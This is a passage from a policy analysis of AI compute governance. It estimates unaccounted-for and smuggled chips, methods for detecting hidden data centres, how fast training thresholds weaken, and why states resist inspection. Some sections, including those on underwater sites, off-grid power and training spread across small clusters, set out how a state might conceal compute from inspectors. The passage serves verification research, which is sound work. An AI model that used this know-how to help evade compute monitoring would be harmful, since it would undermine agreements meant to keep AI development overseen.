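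Universities and small cloud companies have little reason to publish how many chips they own, so an unknown owner isn't necessarily a secretive one. Lists of sites are even less complete than lists of owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers about 15% of the total, or 3 million chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 systems found in public sources and estimates that they had 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The list includes only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database. Those runs produced well-known models, so most of the gaps probably come from patchy reporting.

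A known owner may have chips in an unknown place. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Anyone working from sales records would have listed all 136,000 under a known owner. Nobody has established in court what happened to the other 50,000.

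Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit holds only if the owners of the traced chips keep them where they say they do, and a government that wanted a secret site could order a known company to supply chips for it. But many different owners probably hold the unaccounted-for chips, so a single hidden cluster of a million seems very unlikely.

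The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, is more optimistic about tracing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres and the rest could be traced through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. The missing 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000.

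These counts describe the stock around the end of 2025, and it has grown since. If the stock doubled and 5% of it were still unaccounted for, 2 million chips would be missing. According to a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be a missing share of 1.5% if the world's stock had reached 100 million by then.

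### Looking for buildings

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above, but it is less distinctive at smaller sites.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
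| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Looking for towers narrows a search considerably, but 3% of a million small buildings is still 30,000. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with nothing distinctive visible from outside.

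Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, below which inspectors would miss many sites even if nobody hid them. This figure relies heavily on one experiment. In 2025, Clymer built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

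Four misses are too few to establish a limit. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Clymer's sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere between about 3,000 and 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites Clymer included. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

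Deciding which of a country's buildings to look at is also harder than recognising a data centre in a picture. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or database. Epoch AI adds that the many data centres below 100 megawatts, which is ten times the size at which Clymer's program succeeded, could together hold a lot of AI compute.

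Even the largest sites need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two of them, Khazna's in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's in Memphis, with the public record of their construction. It found inconsistencies and concluded that company announcements and permits are not reliable enough on their own.

Electricity records provide a second clue. A data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. US officials have identified 137 such mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could visit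 that many, but the United States alone has millions of electricity customers comparable to a 100-kilowatt data centre.

The detection limit is measured in megawatts, so it will correspond to more compute each year. Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers' performance per watt rose by 34% a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 18,000 after two years and 43,000 after five, but would look the same in satellite images.

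### When the owner is hiding the site

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to conceal anything. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress that this is very uncertain and that sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with its own generators doesn't appear in a utility's records, and an underground one may show little from above. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery might reveal an underground site, but they have to be close by, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

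Researchers have studied the seabed in detail as one possible hiding place. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could secretly train a frontier model there on 100,000 H100s. An underwater data centre consists of sealed steel capsules on the seabed. A cable from the shore brings power and data, and the sea cools the machines. Microsoft kept one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial ones off Hainan. These are all far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be. Microsoft's drew 240 kilowatts, while 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment would need 150 to 200 megawatts, in 75 to 100 capsules, each larger than any that researchers have confirmed underwater.

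Power and cooling would be manageable for an undersea site, since existing submarine cables carry gigawatts. The main obstacle is maintenance. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a site with 100,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every half hour. Many repairs only require unplugging a network connector and plugging it back in, but somebody has to be there to do it. The servers in Microsoft's undersea capsule failed at about an eighth of the usual rate, which the company attributed partly to the dry nitrogen inside, but nitrogen does not prevent faults in optical connections. A state could install many spare chips and duplicate links instead of making repairs, but this would be expensive and involve long delays.

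Once running, the capsules would be hard for an outsider to find. In most coastal waters, currents would dilute the heat until it warmed the surface by less than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Satellites could detect the heat more easily in still water. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts would warm a calm lake's surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when less of the water mixes.

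The transformers would also hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might detect this from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so inspectors would probably need a sonar survey of the seabed to confirm the source. The microphone would usually have to be in the host's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. An agreement could allow such sensors and surveys, and a state that refused them would attract suspicion.

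Construction is much easier to see. Making the capsules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, and satellites can watch their shipyards. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the power cables such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, so analysts can look for one that has stopped broadcasting near a coast. Later visits by repair ships would give analysts more chances to detect the site. But a state that finished construction before an agreement began might avoid this scrutiny.

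Teague and colleagues therefore think that a state would be more likely to hide a data centre on land, in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Technicians can reach the chips easily there, and deliveries and staff attract little attention. Such a site may be easier to find once it is running, but its construction is far less conspicuous, and inspectors would have many more industrial buildings to check than submarine shipyards. Larger sites are harder to disguise. A warehouse that uses 10 megawatts might pass for a cold store or a small factory, but few warehouses have a supply of 150 megawatts.

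### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape official notice. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first calculation estimates how many chips were diverted from legitimate trade. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Two cases, Megaspeed's and one in which US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for almost 90% of these. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

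The answer depends mostly on that last adjustment. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really arrived, and journalists and officials notice 80% of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. The total is 600,000 if they notice 25%, and 1.5 million if they notice 10%. Epoch AI's middle assumption of 25% is an informed guess, based partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

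In the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers selling these chips in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. Epoch AI notes that averaging the two sets of results narrowed the final range, so the published range may understate the uncertainty.

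Smuggled chips are hidden from American officials but not necessarily from Chinese ones, since selling them is legal in China and dealers advertise them online. They are probably scattered, because one dealer described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips and the New York Times reported a single order of 2,000. If China joined an agreement, it could declare the smuggled chips like any others.

Smuggled chips may also explain much of the million that are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.1 million listed under China in the ownership count. The smuggled chips are therefore probably among the 3.4 million with small or unknown owners.

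### China's total

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up everything that Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
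| Rented in other countries | 1 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article worked from the computing power needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the first article still describes the answer as unknowable within a tight range, because a single news story can change the estimates. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Its smuggling estimate and Epoch AI's also both draw on a study by the Center for a New American Security, so their rough match is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

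The largest item, rented compute, is uncertain for a different reason. The data centres are outside China and their operators know at least whom they bill, but when ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, none would say. Better customer records would remove much of this uncertainty without a search for hidden data centres.

Excluding the rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech in which the country's AI computing power was given as 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, that is 1.59 million H100-equivalents. The two figures may not be comparable, because the government's may cover different chips or be based on a different numerical precision.

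But suppose China declared 1.59 million under an agreement. That would be roughly 200,000 below outsiders' own estimate, well within its margin of error, so they couldn't tell whether the gap was a miscount or two secret clusters of 100,000.

### The record of intelligence agencies

Governments know more than journalists do, so their past estimates may be a better guide. Clymer writes in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that intelligence agencies have estimated covert assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15%. His supporting chart compares past estimates with what later proved true, but the text doesn't explain how he chose the cases. The choice matters because people are more likely to learn the truth about some weapons programmes than others.

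An intelligence agency can also have a low median error and still make some very large mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

Taken at face value, a 15% error on China's 1.8 million chips would be 270,000 chips, and half of all estimates would be off by more. Clymer expects compute to be easier to count than missiles, but he doubts that anyone would notice if China moved 5% of its compute, about 90,000 chips, to secret sites.

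Public estimates of compute may already be almost as good as the record Clymer describes. If errors follow a bell curve, that record's median error of 15% corresponds to a 90% range of about 37% either way. ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute runs from 36% below its median to 71% above it, which is about the same as the record's range on the low side and about twice as wide on the high side.

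It is hard to say whether the 15% figure applies to chips. Chips are easier to count than weapons in some ways, because a few companies make most of them, private buyers pay for them, and large numbers need a lot of power. But they are also small, dealers trade them, and the stock grows so fast that an estimate soon goes out of date. The figure is a reasonable warning against expecting precision, but not a basis for deciding how strict an agreement needs to be.

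Researchers could directly measure the error in estimates of how many AI chips a country has. A friendly government could register every AI chip in its territory and keep the total secret while outside analysts estimated it by their usual methods. Repeating this in several countries would produce a record of errors specific to chips, although none of those governments would be trying to deceive anyone.

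### What would narrow the uncertainty

Production records would probably help most. Inspectors could subtract the chips that owners had declared and those that had worn out from the number made to find how many were missing. But a 1% error in a production total of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, so a rough estimate from company revenues would not be good enough. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' and packagers' own records, including those of Chinese chipmakers.

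A state's declarations on joining an agreement would give inspectors a figure to compare with those records. They would also shorten the search, because analysts could rule out every declared data centre and study the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from then on, they have to search for old ones only once. After that, the hidden stock would only shrink, as chips wore out.

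Inspectors can compare purchases with what is in the building. That comparison exposed the gap at Megaspeed but didn't show where the chips had gone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests checking customs data for imports that exceed what a region's declared sites could use. It also describes Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. To help find undeclared sites, states could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as they have under nuclear treaties.

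Several weak detection methods can add up to a fairly strong one. If satellites, purchase records and informants each independently had a 40% chance of revealing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would succeed is 78%. In practice, the three methods would not be fully independent. For example, an underground military site with chips bought before anyone kept records might escape all three.

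Of the ways to find a hidden site, informants depend least on what it looks like. A large hidden cluster needs builders, electricians and people to replace failed parts, and any of them might report it if offered protection and a reward. American financial regulators paid a total of $83 million to three people who reported misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, after a $415 million settlement. A government could make it very dangerous for its own citizens to report a secret site, so an agreement might have to offer them a safe way out of the country. An informant may be the only realistic way to find 1,000 chips in a rented building that has a handful of staff and uses about as much power as a hotel.

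## How much unmonitored computing power is too much?

To judge whether a given number of unmonitored chips is dangerous, governments need to know what the chips could train. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs 5×10^14 operations per second, or about 1.6×10^22 in a year. The table applies this rate to four cluster sizes.

| H100s | Where the size comes from | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP |
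|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Cap in the strictest draft treaty | 2.5×10^23 | 40 years | 1,980 years |
| 750 | US limit on renting to Chinese companies without a licence | 1.2×10^25 | 10 months | 42 years |
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest site that satellites find reliably | 1.6×10^26 | 23 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Upper end of what a government might conceal | 1.6×10^27 | 2.3 days | 116 days |

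A site near the limit of detection could therefore exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days, and New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in under eight months. It would need more than three years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP. But it could repeat the training of a good open model much sooner. MIRI estimates that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, which 10,000 chips could do in about 12 days.

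The largest training runs have probably grown since 2025, though developers often keep their training compute secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2×10^27 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s 15 months.

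Training with 8-bit numbers could halve all these times, but a secret developer would also need compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer without enough compute for large tests may waste the main run on changes that fail at that scale.

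### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

Over time, people can train better models within a fixed FLOP threshold. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Chips also get cheaper, and Scher and Thiergart cite a gain of about 1.3 times a year in computing power per dollar. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, that would nearly quadruple the effective compute a fixed budget buys each year.

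The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, and Epoch AI gives it a 95% range of 1.5 to 64. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all put the rate at about threefold or fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another is based on the falling price of using models, not training them.

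*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate better methods from larger runs, the researchers used families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes, which show how much ability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods and data, and their main estimate of it is a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on the family. The family comparison uses only 12 models, all of them Meta's Llama models, so the range is probably more informative than the main estimate.

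The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found the least compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score, and by almost 60 in a weighted average. In one comparison, a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba outscored a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier while using about a tenth as much training compute, which is equivalent to a fall by a factor of roughly 40 a year.

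Catching up is easier than going first because later developers can train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In an early case described by Epoch AI, a small model kept 97% of the original's ability and took 3% of the compute to train. The catch-up estimates include this effect and some of the gains from post-training.

A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the method was unreliable because the estimated rate of progress ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year depending on the score. The reader also thought that developers had tuned newer models to the benchmarks. The post acknowledges the uncertainty and forecasts a rate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

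All of these estimates come from comparing models that companies happened to build, so they can be biased. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* points out that the estimates will be too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, and too high if those developers use the least. The Epoch AI article, whose author worked on two of the studies, gives a guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A government could reasonably plan for a rate between 3 and 10, but it shouldn't rely on any single figure.

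### Do small clusters gain as much?

If better training methods mainly help large runs, thresholds for small clusters weaken more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing recent improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including others described in the literature, they estimate that the total gain at small scale from 2012 to 2023 was less than 100-fold, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. That is an annual gain of at most about 1.5 times, instead of 2.5.

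They attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older language model design, to the transformers developers use today. In their experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

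This result is less reassuring about a cluster of 16 H100s than it first appears, because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in two minutes. Epoch AI calculates from the same results a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, which is closer to what such a cluster could do in a year. That estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude and leaves out most of the gains from better data and post-training.

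*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for why better methods have favoured large runs. Developers were building ever larger clusters, so they may have looked for methods that suited large runs. If so, an agreement that banned large runs would encourage researchers to find methods that work well on small ones, and the historical rate for small clusters would be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

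The assumed rate at which computing requirements fall makes a large difference within a few years. Suppose training a model to have a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of 6 each year, it falls by a factor of 216 in three years, to about 5×10^23 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed to do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
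| 1.5 times | Very small models | 3×10^25 | 1,900 |
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4×10^24 | 235 |
| 6 times | Benchmark scores, adjusted for compute | 5×10^23 | 29 |
| 16 times | Catching up, median | 2×10^22 | 2 |
| 60 times | Catching up, weighted average | 5×10^20 | 1, for 11 days |

The last two rows are hard to believe as forecasts. Epoch AI notes that even a rate of 10 times a year, applied to the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, would imply a millionfold gain, which seems too large for changes in algorithms alone to explain. But at 3 to 6 times a year, a few racks could in three years reach a threshold that only a large data centre can reach today.

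Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A regime that assumed steady progress would have little warning of another such discovery.

### Training over ordinary internet links

A limit on the number of chips at one site is useful only if chips at different sites can't easily train a model together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections at every step, and an internet connection is too slow for that. Newer methods exchange them much less often:

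1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, perhaps several hundred.
3. The sites send one another the total change in their weights, average the changes and apply the result to the starting copy.
4. They all continue from the merged copy.

For a model with 32 billion weights, one set of changes is about 64 gigabytes, which takes eight and a half minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If each training step takes a minute, exchanging changes after every step would leave the chips idle almost 90% of the time, while exchanging them every 500 steps would reduce that to less than 2%. But the copies drift apart between merges, so the final model may learn less from the same amount of compute. Each site also needs enough memory to train a whole copy.

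Decentralised training is still far behind training in one place. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the largest successful decentralised run used about 0.1% of the computing power of a frontier run. If a frontier run uses 5×10^26 FLOP, the decentralised run used about 5×10^23, slightly more than GPT-3 used in 2020. At the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the computing power used in frontier training would take about five years to grow a thousandfold.

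A lag of five years leaves a wide margin for a regime that covers only frontier runs. The margin is much smaller under MIRI's draft treaty, because its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, only twice the size of that run. If splitting a run across sites did not slow it down, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could reach that threshold in about two weeks. The sites would count as one cluster under the draft, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announces a research report on this problem.

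### Post-training and inference

Most efficiency estimates barely cover post-training because developers publish few figures for it. The available evidence suggests large gains. Epoch AI lists one study in which a single post-training technique usually improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. Another study found that early reasoning models gained about a factor of 10 on science and mathematics tests.

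The owner of a small cluster can also start from a published model and skip pre-training. The cluster's yearly output in FLOP then greatly understates how capable a model the owner can end up with. A threshold that counts the model's whole training history, as the EU's does, would in principle cover the resulting model, but a check on the cluster alone would show only a small training job.

Training thresholds also don't count the compute used at inference. A reasoning model can do better by writing out a longer chain of intermediate steps, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Two people with the same model can therefore get very different capabilities from it, depending on how many chips each can use.

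A cluster that is too small to train a frontier model may still be able to run many copies of one. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, a third as many as training on a token. Suppose a stolen or published model has 100 billion active weights and the chips reach 10% of peak speed. Then 10,000 H100s could produce about 5 million tokens per second, enough to run 100,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. The same cluster would take over three years to complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP.

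How much this matters depends on the cost of a harmful task. The MIRI estimate of the catch-up rate leaves out inference costs on the grounds that they are small compared with the budgets of many bad actors, and cites a study in which a successful cyber exploit cost about $24. A reader replied that cost still matters for tasks at the edge of what models can do. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model needed less compute to train but cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer. Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore came from shifting compute to inference.

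A limit on computing speed deals with inference better than a limit on total training operations does, because it restricts how many copies an owner can run at once. The 16-chip cap works this way, as do the speed limits proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. Such limits offer little protection if a single copy is dangerous, in which case governments would have to monitor inference too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement depends on progress continuing to require large training runs, and that reasoning models may be an early sign that this is changing.

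### Absolute and relative danger

Some people would set the limit according to what a model trained with unmonitored computing power could do, regardless of whether others have better models. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if the leading companies had much stronger models. On this view, the limit has to prevent any unmonitored cluster from training a model above a fixed level of ability, so it must fall as better methods reach that level with less computing power.

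Others, including Aarne and Petrie, think the danger depends on how far an unmonitored developer is behind everyone else, because the leaders can use their head start to build defences. A developer with 1% of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in about four years if the gap shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, but in 20 months if it shrinks by a factor of 16. Four years may be enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but 20 months is a short time to change how hospitals or power companies buy and update their systems.

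A head start helps less where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues add that even if defenders could eventually secure every important computer system, attackers might have capable models before that work was finished.

The risk from a hidden cluster depends heavily on whether monitored developers are still training. Suppose a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 1.6×10^27 operations a year, and the largest monitored run of 2026 uses 2×10^27. If the largest monitored runs keep growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, then after two years they will use about 21 times as many operations as the hidden cluster can perform in a year. The hidden developer might still do harm, but it would be unlikely to overtake the monitored developers.

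If monitored developers stop in 2026, the hidden cluster could produce a run of the same size in 15 months. After that, any further improvement could put its owner ahead of every developer that complied. The same chips would give their owner less of an advantage if monitored developers kept training, so a regime that stops training needs a much lower limit on unmonitored compute than one that only requires notice of large runs.

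Stopping also makes things harder for the hidden developer, which gets no new published methods from the frontier and no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation can reduce the computing needed for an existing ability but doesn't give a developer abilities that the best existing model lacks. The 16- to 60-fold estimates are therefore relevant to how fast today's abilities spread, but much less so to how soon a secret laboratory could go beyond the frontier, where it would have to find its own methods with its own staff.

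If a regime allows frontier training to continue, the relative argument is reasonable for most kinds of harm, though biology needs separate rules. The absolute argument is much stronger for a regime that stops training. Under the relative argument, governments would raise the limit as the frontier grows, so a limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP would reach about 7×10^27 after three years. Under the absolute argument, they would lower it to track a fixed ability. It would fall to between 5×10^23 and 4×10^24 FLOP over the same period if training methods became 3 to 6 times more efficient each year.

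### Where to put the limit, and when to move it

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which asked experts for their views on 98 statements, found them divided over what role compute thresholds should play. Better measurements could show what a given amount of compute can produce, but they would not settle how much risk people should accept.

Existing scaling laws don't show how much unmonitored computing power is too much. They predict how much a model's errors in predicting text will fall as compute grows, and MIRI points out that this drop is hard to translate into real abilities. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same. If a research ban kept both fixed, the predictions would become more useful.

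Researchers could measure directly how much computing is too much by training models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP each year, using the best methods available, and testing them for the abilities that worry governments. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so the computing for all three would cost little more than that. Adding a 10^25 FLOP run would cost perhaps another ten million. A licensed laboratory would have to do the work under tight security, because a recipe for getting dangerous abilities from little compute would itself be dangerous.

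The tests should include post-training, and each model should run at several inference budgets, such as $10, $1,000 and $100,000 per task. Only some of the models should learn from a stronger model's answers, to distinguish catching up with the frontier from advancing it. The test questions would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't tune models to them.

Repeating the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues with much larger models, as Epoch AI suggests, would also help. If methods that save compute at 10^26 FLOP save far less at 10^23, governments could leave small clusters unmonitored for longer. If the savings are similar at both scales, even a low cap on cluster size would soon become too loose.

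One published forecast is now due for checking. In late 2025, the MIRI author predicted that by 29 September 2026 some developer would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model trained with 3.8×10^24 FLOP, using only about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range of 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index over time, so a fair check would use the 2025 version.

How often governments should revise the limit depends on how much error they can tolerate. If they can accept a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a dangerous ability before lowering the limit, they would have to lower it every 25 months if that compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, every 15 months if it falls by a factor of 6, and every 10 months if it falls by a factor of 16. It would be sensible to start with an annual review and the power to act immediately if a test or new discovery showed a sudden jump.

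Governments could instead start with a larger safety margin. MIRI's draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24, a factor of 100 larger. MIRI describes this as gambling that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 isn't enough with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards. If 10^24 FLOP were just short of enough at the start, secret research would use up the factor of 100 in about four years if it cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year, or in about two and a half years if it cut it by a factor of 6. A secret laboratory would probably progress more slowly than today's industry, but nobody has measured how much more slowly.

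## Who would accept monitoring that others escape?

Even if governments agreed on a limit, some state or company would have to let inspectors in first. A state or company that admits inspectors reveals things it would rather hide, and may give up models it could have built. In return it gets some assurance about others who have joined, but none about those who haven't. Sceptics doubt that anyone with much at stake will accept those terms, or keep to them for long.

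### The sceptics' case

One complaint is that monitoring could expose members' secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector may ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. A state outside the regime discloses none of this, and its spies may be able to steal what members have told the inspectors.

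Monitoring also restrains honest developers more than dishonest ones, because a limit slows those who break it only if they get caught. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a limit that American companies obey and Chinese companies evade would make the United States less safe.

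Companies and countries that stay outside the monitoring benefit, because customers, investors and researchers can move to them to avoid limits. Governments can discourage some of this. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), although he was promoting construction at home, not monitoring.

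Daley argues that these problems feed one another:

1. A state worries about what a rival could work out from its data, so it provides less.
2. With less data, inspectors are less certain that the state is complying.
3. Politicians and officials whose consent the agreement needs point to this uncertainty and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the state more worried about its secrets.

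Better AI can speed up this loop. A program that recognises a forbidden run from sparse records may also be able to work out a laboratory's schedule from them. Stored records become more revealing as such programs improve, so a state has to consider what a rival might learn from them years later. Improving the monitoring equipment could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley supports monitoring and presents the loop as a problem its designers need to plan for.

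### Why arms control is rare

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. In Daley's account of their work, each state needs to see enough to judge whether the other is complying, but the same access may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is both informative enough and safe enough.

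Suppose two governments would each prefer that neither trained a certain model, and inspectors need both a count of a site's chips and a sample of its training records to rule out a large hidden run. If the host could safely show the chips but not the records, the governments couldn't reach an agreement. This problem is greatest when satellites and spies can't determine whether a hidden run is taking place, and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

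Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider two features of a technology: how easily outsiders can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, and how far it is integrated into civilian life. A missile silo is large and fixed in place, and it resembles little else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a building that also holds unrelated commercial secrets. These problems help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing international inspectorate, though disputes over biodefence and export controls also played a part.

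Daley puts large AI clusters somewhere between silos and fermenters. Combined with the earlier evidence on detection, his account suggests roughly these positions:

| Technology | Can outsiders distinguish its uses? | How integrated is it into civilian life? |
|---|---|---|
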